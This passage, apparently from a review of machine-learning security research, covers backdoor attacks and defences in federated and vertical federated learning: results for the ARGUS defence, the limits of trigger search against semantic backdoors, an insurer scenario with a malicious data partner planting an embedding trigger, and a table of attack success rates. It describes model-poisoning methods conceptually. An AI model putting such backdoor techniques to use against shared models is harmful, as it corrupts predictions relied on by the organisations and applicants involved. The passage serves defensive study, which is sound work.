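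Biswas and colleagues tested ARGUS with 16 clients, two of them malicious, and three neighbours per client. On CIFAR-10 with very uneven data (α = 0.25), ARGUS cut the attack success rate from 78.0% to 6.9%, while Multi-Krum cut it to 17.8%. Accuracy with ARGUS was 45.6%, close to the 48.4% that clients would reach if they knew who the attackers were. Clients rejected more than 80% of the models they received when they relied only on their own searches, but 14% when they compared their results with other clients.

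Biswas and colleagues state that semantic backdoors fall outside their method, ARGUS, and remain an open problem in decentralised learning. Like Neural Cleanse, its trigger search is poorly suited to natural triggers such as green cars or planes from a particular airline. Even if two neighbours each found a pattern that made the model classify cars as birds, the patterns would probably differ, and ARGUS would treat them as a false alarm. The defence is therefore weaker against attackers who use natural inputs than against those who add an artificial trigger.

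### Different features of the same records

Companies can also train a model together when they hold different information about the same people. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurer that wants to predict risk from records held by a health centre and a maker of fitness trackers. Each partner turns its data about a person into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and sends it to the insurer, which combines the embeddings to make the prediction. Only the insurer knows the labels or what the model is for.

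A malicious tracker company could add a pattern to its embeddings during training and add it again later to get an applicant accepted. The company takes part in every prediction, so it can always insert its trigger. The backdoor is more like a pixel-trigger backdoor than a semantic one, because the company has to alter the data at prediction time.

Earlier papers report almost perfect success for such attacks. Zhao and colleagues examined 11 versions and found that none is feasible as designed without knowledge the attacker would not normally have, such as which training records belong to the target class or how confident the finished model is. The tracker company may not even know that the model concerns insurance. The researchers also report that success rates dropped sharply on datasets that resemble real collaborations.

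The insurer sees every partner's embeddings and can check whether one partner's are inconsistent with the rest. But it can't simply exclude a suspicious partner the way a federated server can drop a client, because the model needs every partner's embedding to make a prediction. To remove one, the insurer would usually have to rebuild the system.

### Conditions that favour each side

The table compares attack success rates against the same defence under two conditions. The FLPoison figures are averages over seven attacks, including edge-case backdoors, and the other rows use added triggers.

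| What changed | Defence and source | Better for the defender | Better for the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client data, from IID to uneven | FLAME on MNIST, FLPoison | 6.3% | 40.3% |
| Client data, from IID to uneven | Multi-Krum on traffic signs, no server, Bouchiha and colleagues | 4.6% | 84.1% |
| Malicious clients, from 1 to 4 of 10 | FLTrust, Tusar and Sazid | 67% | 100% |
| Size of trigger, from 0.5 to 2 | RepGuard, Tusar and Sazid | 10% | About 100% |
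| Whether the defender knows the trigger | RepGuard, Tusar and Sazid | 12% | 49% |

Uneven data helped the attacker in both rows that test it, but it doesn't always. Multi-Krum's average in FLPoison was about 8% on CIFAR-10 whether the data were IID or uneven. For the edge-case attack alone, uneven data raised the success rate on MNIST from 57.5% to 78.9% when clients trained for several passes, but lowered it from 70.7% to 31.9% when they took a single step.

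The last row probably matters most for natural triggers. In that test, the server applied the attacker's exact trigger to its own clean records and penalised clients whose models' predictions changed. A defender could do the same with an approximate reconstruction of a suspected corner stamp. For an edge-case backdoor, the defender would first have to guess which inputs the attacker chose.
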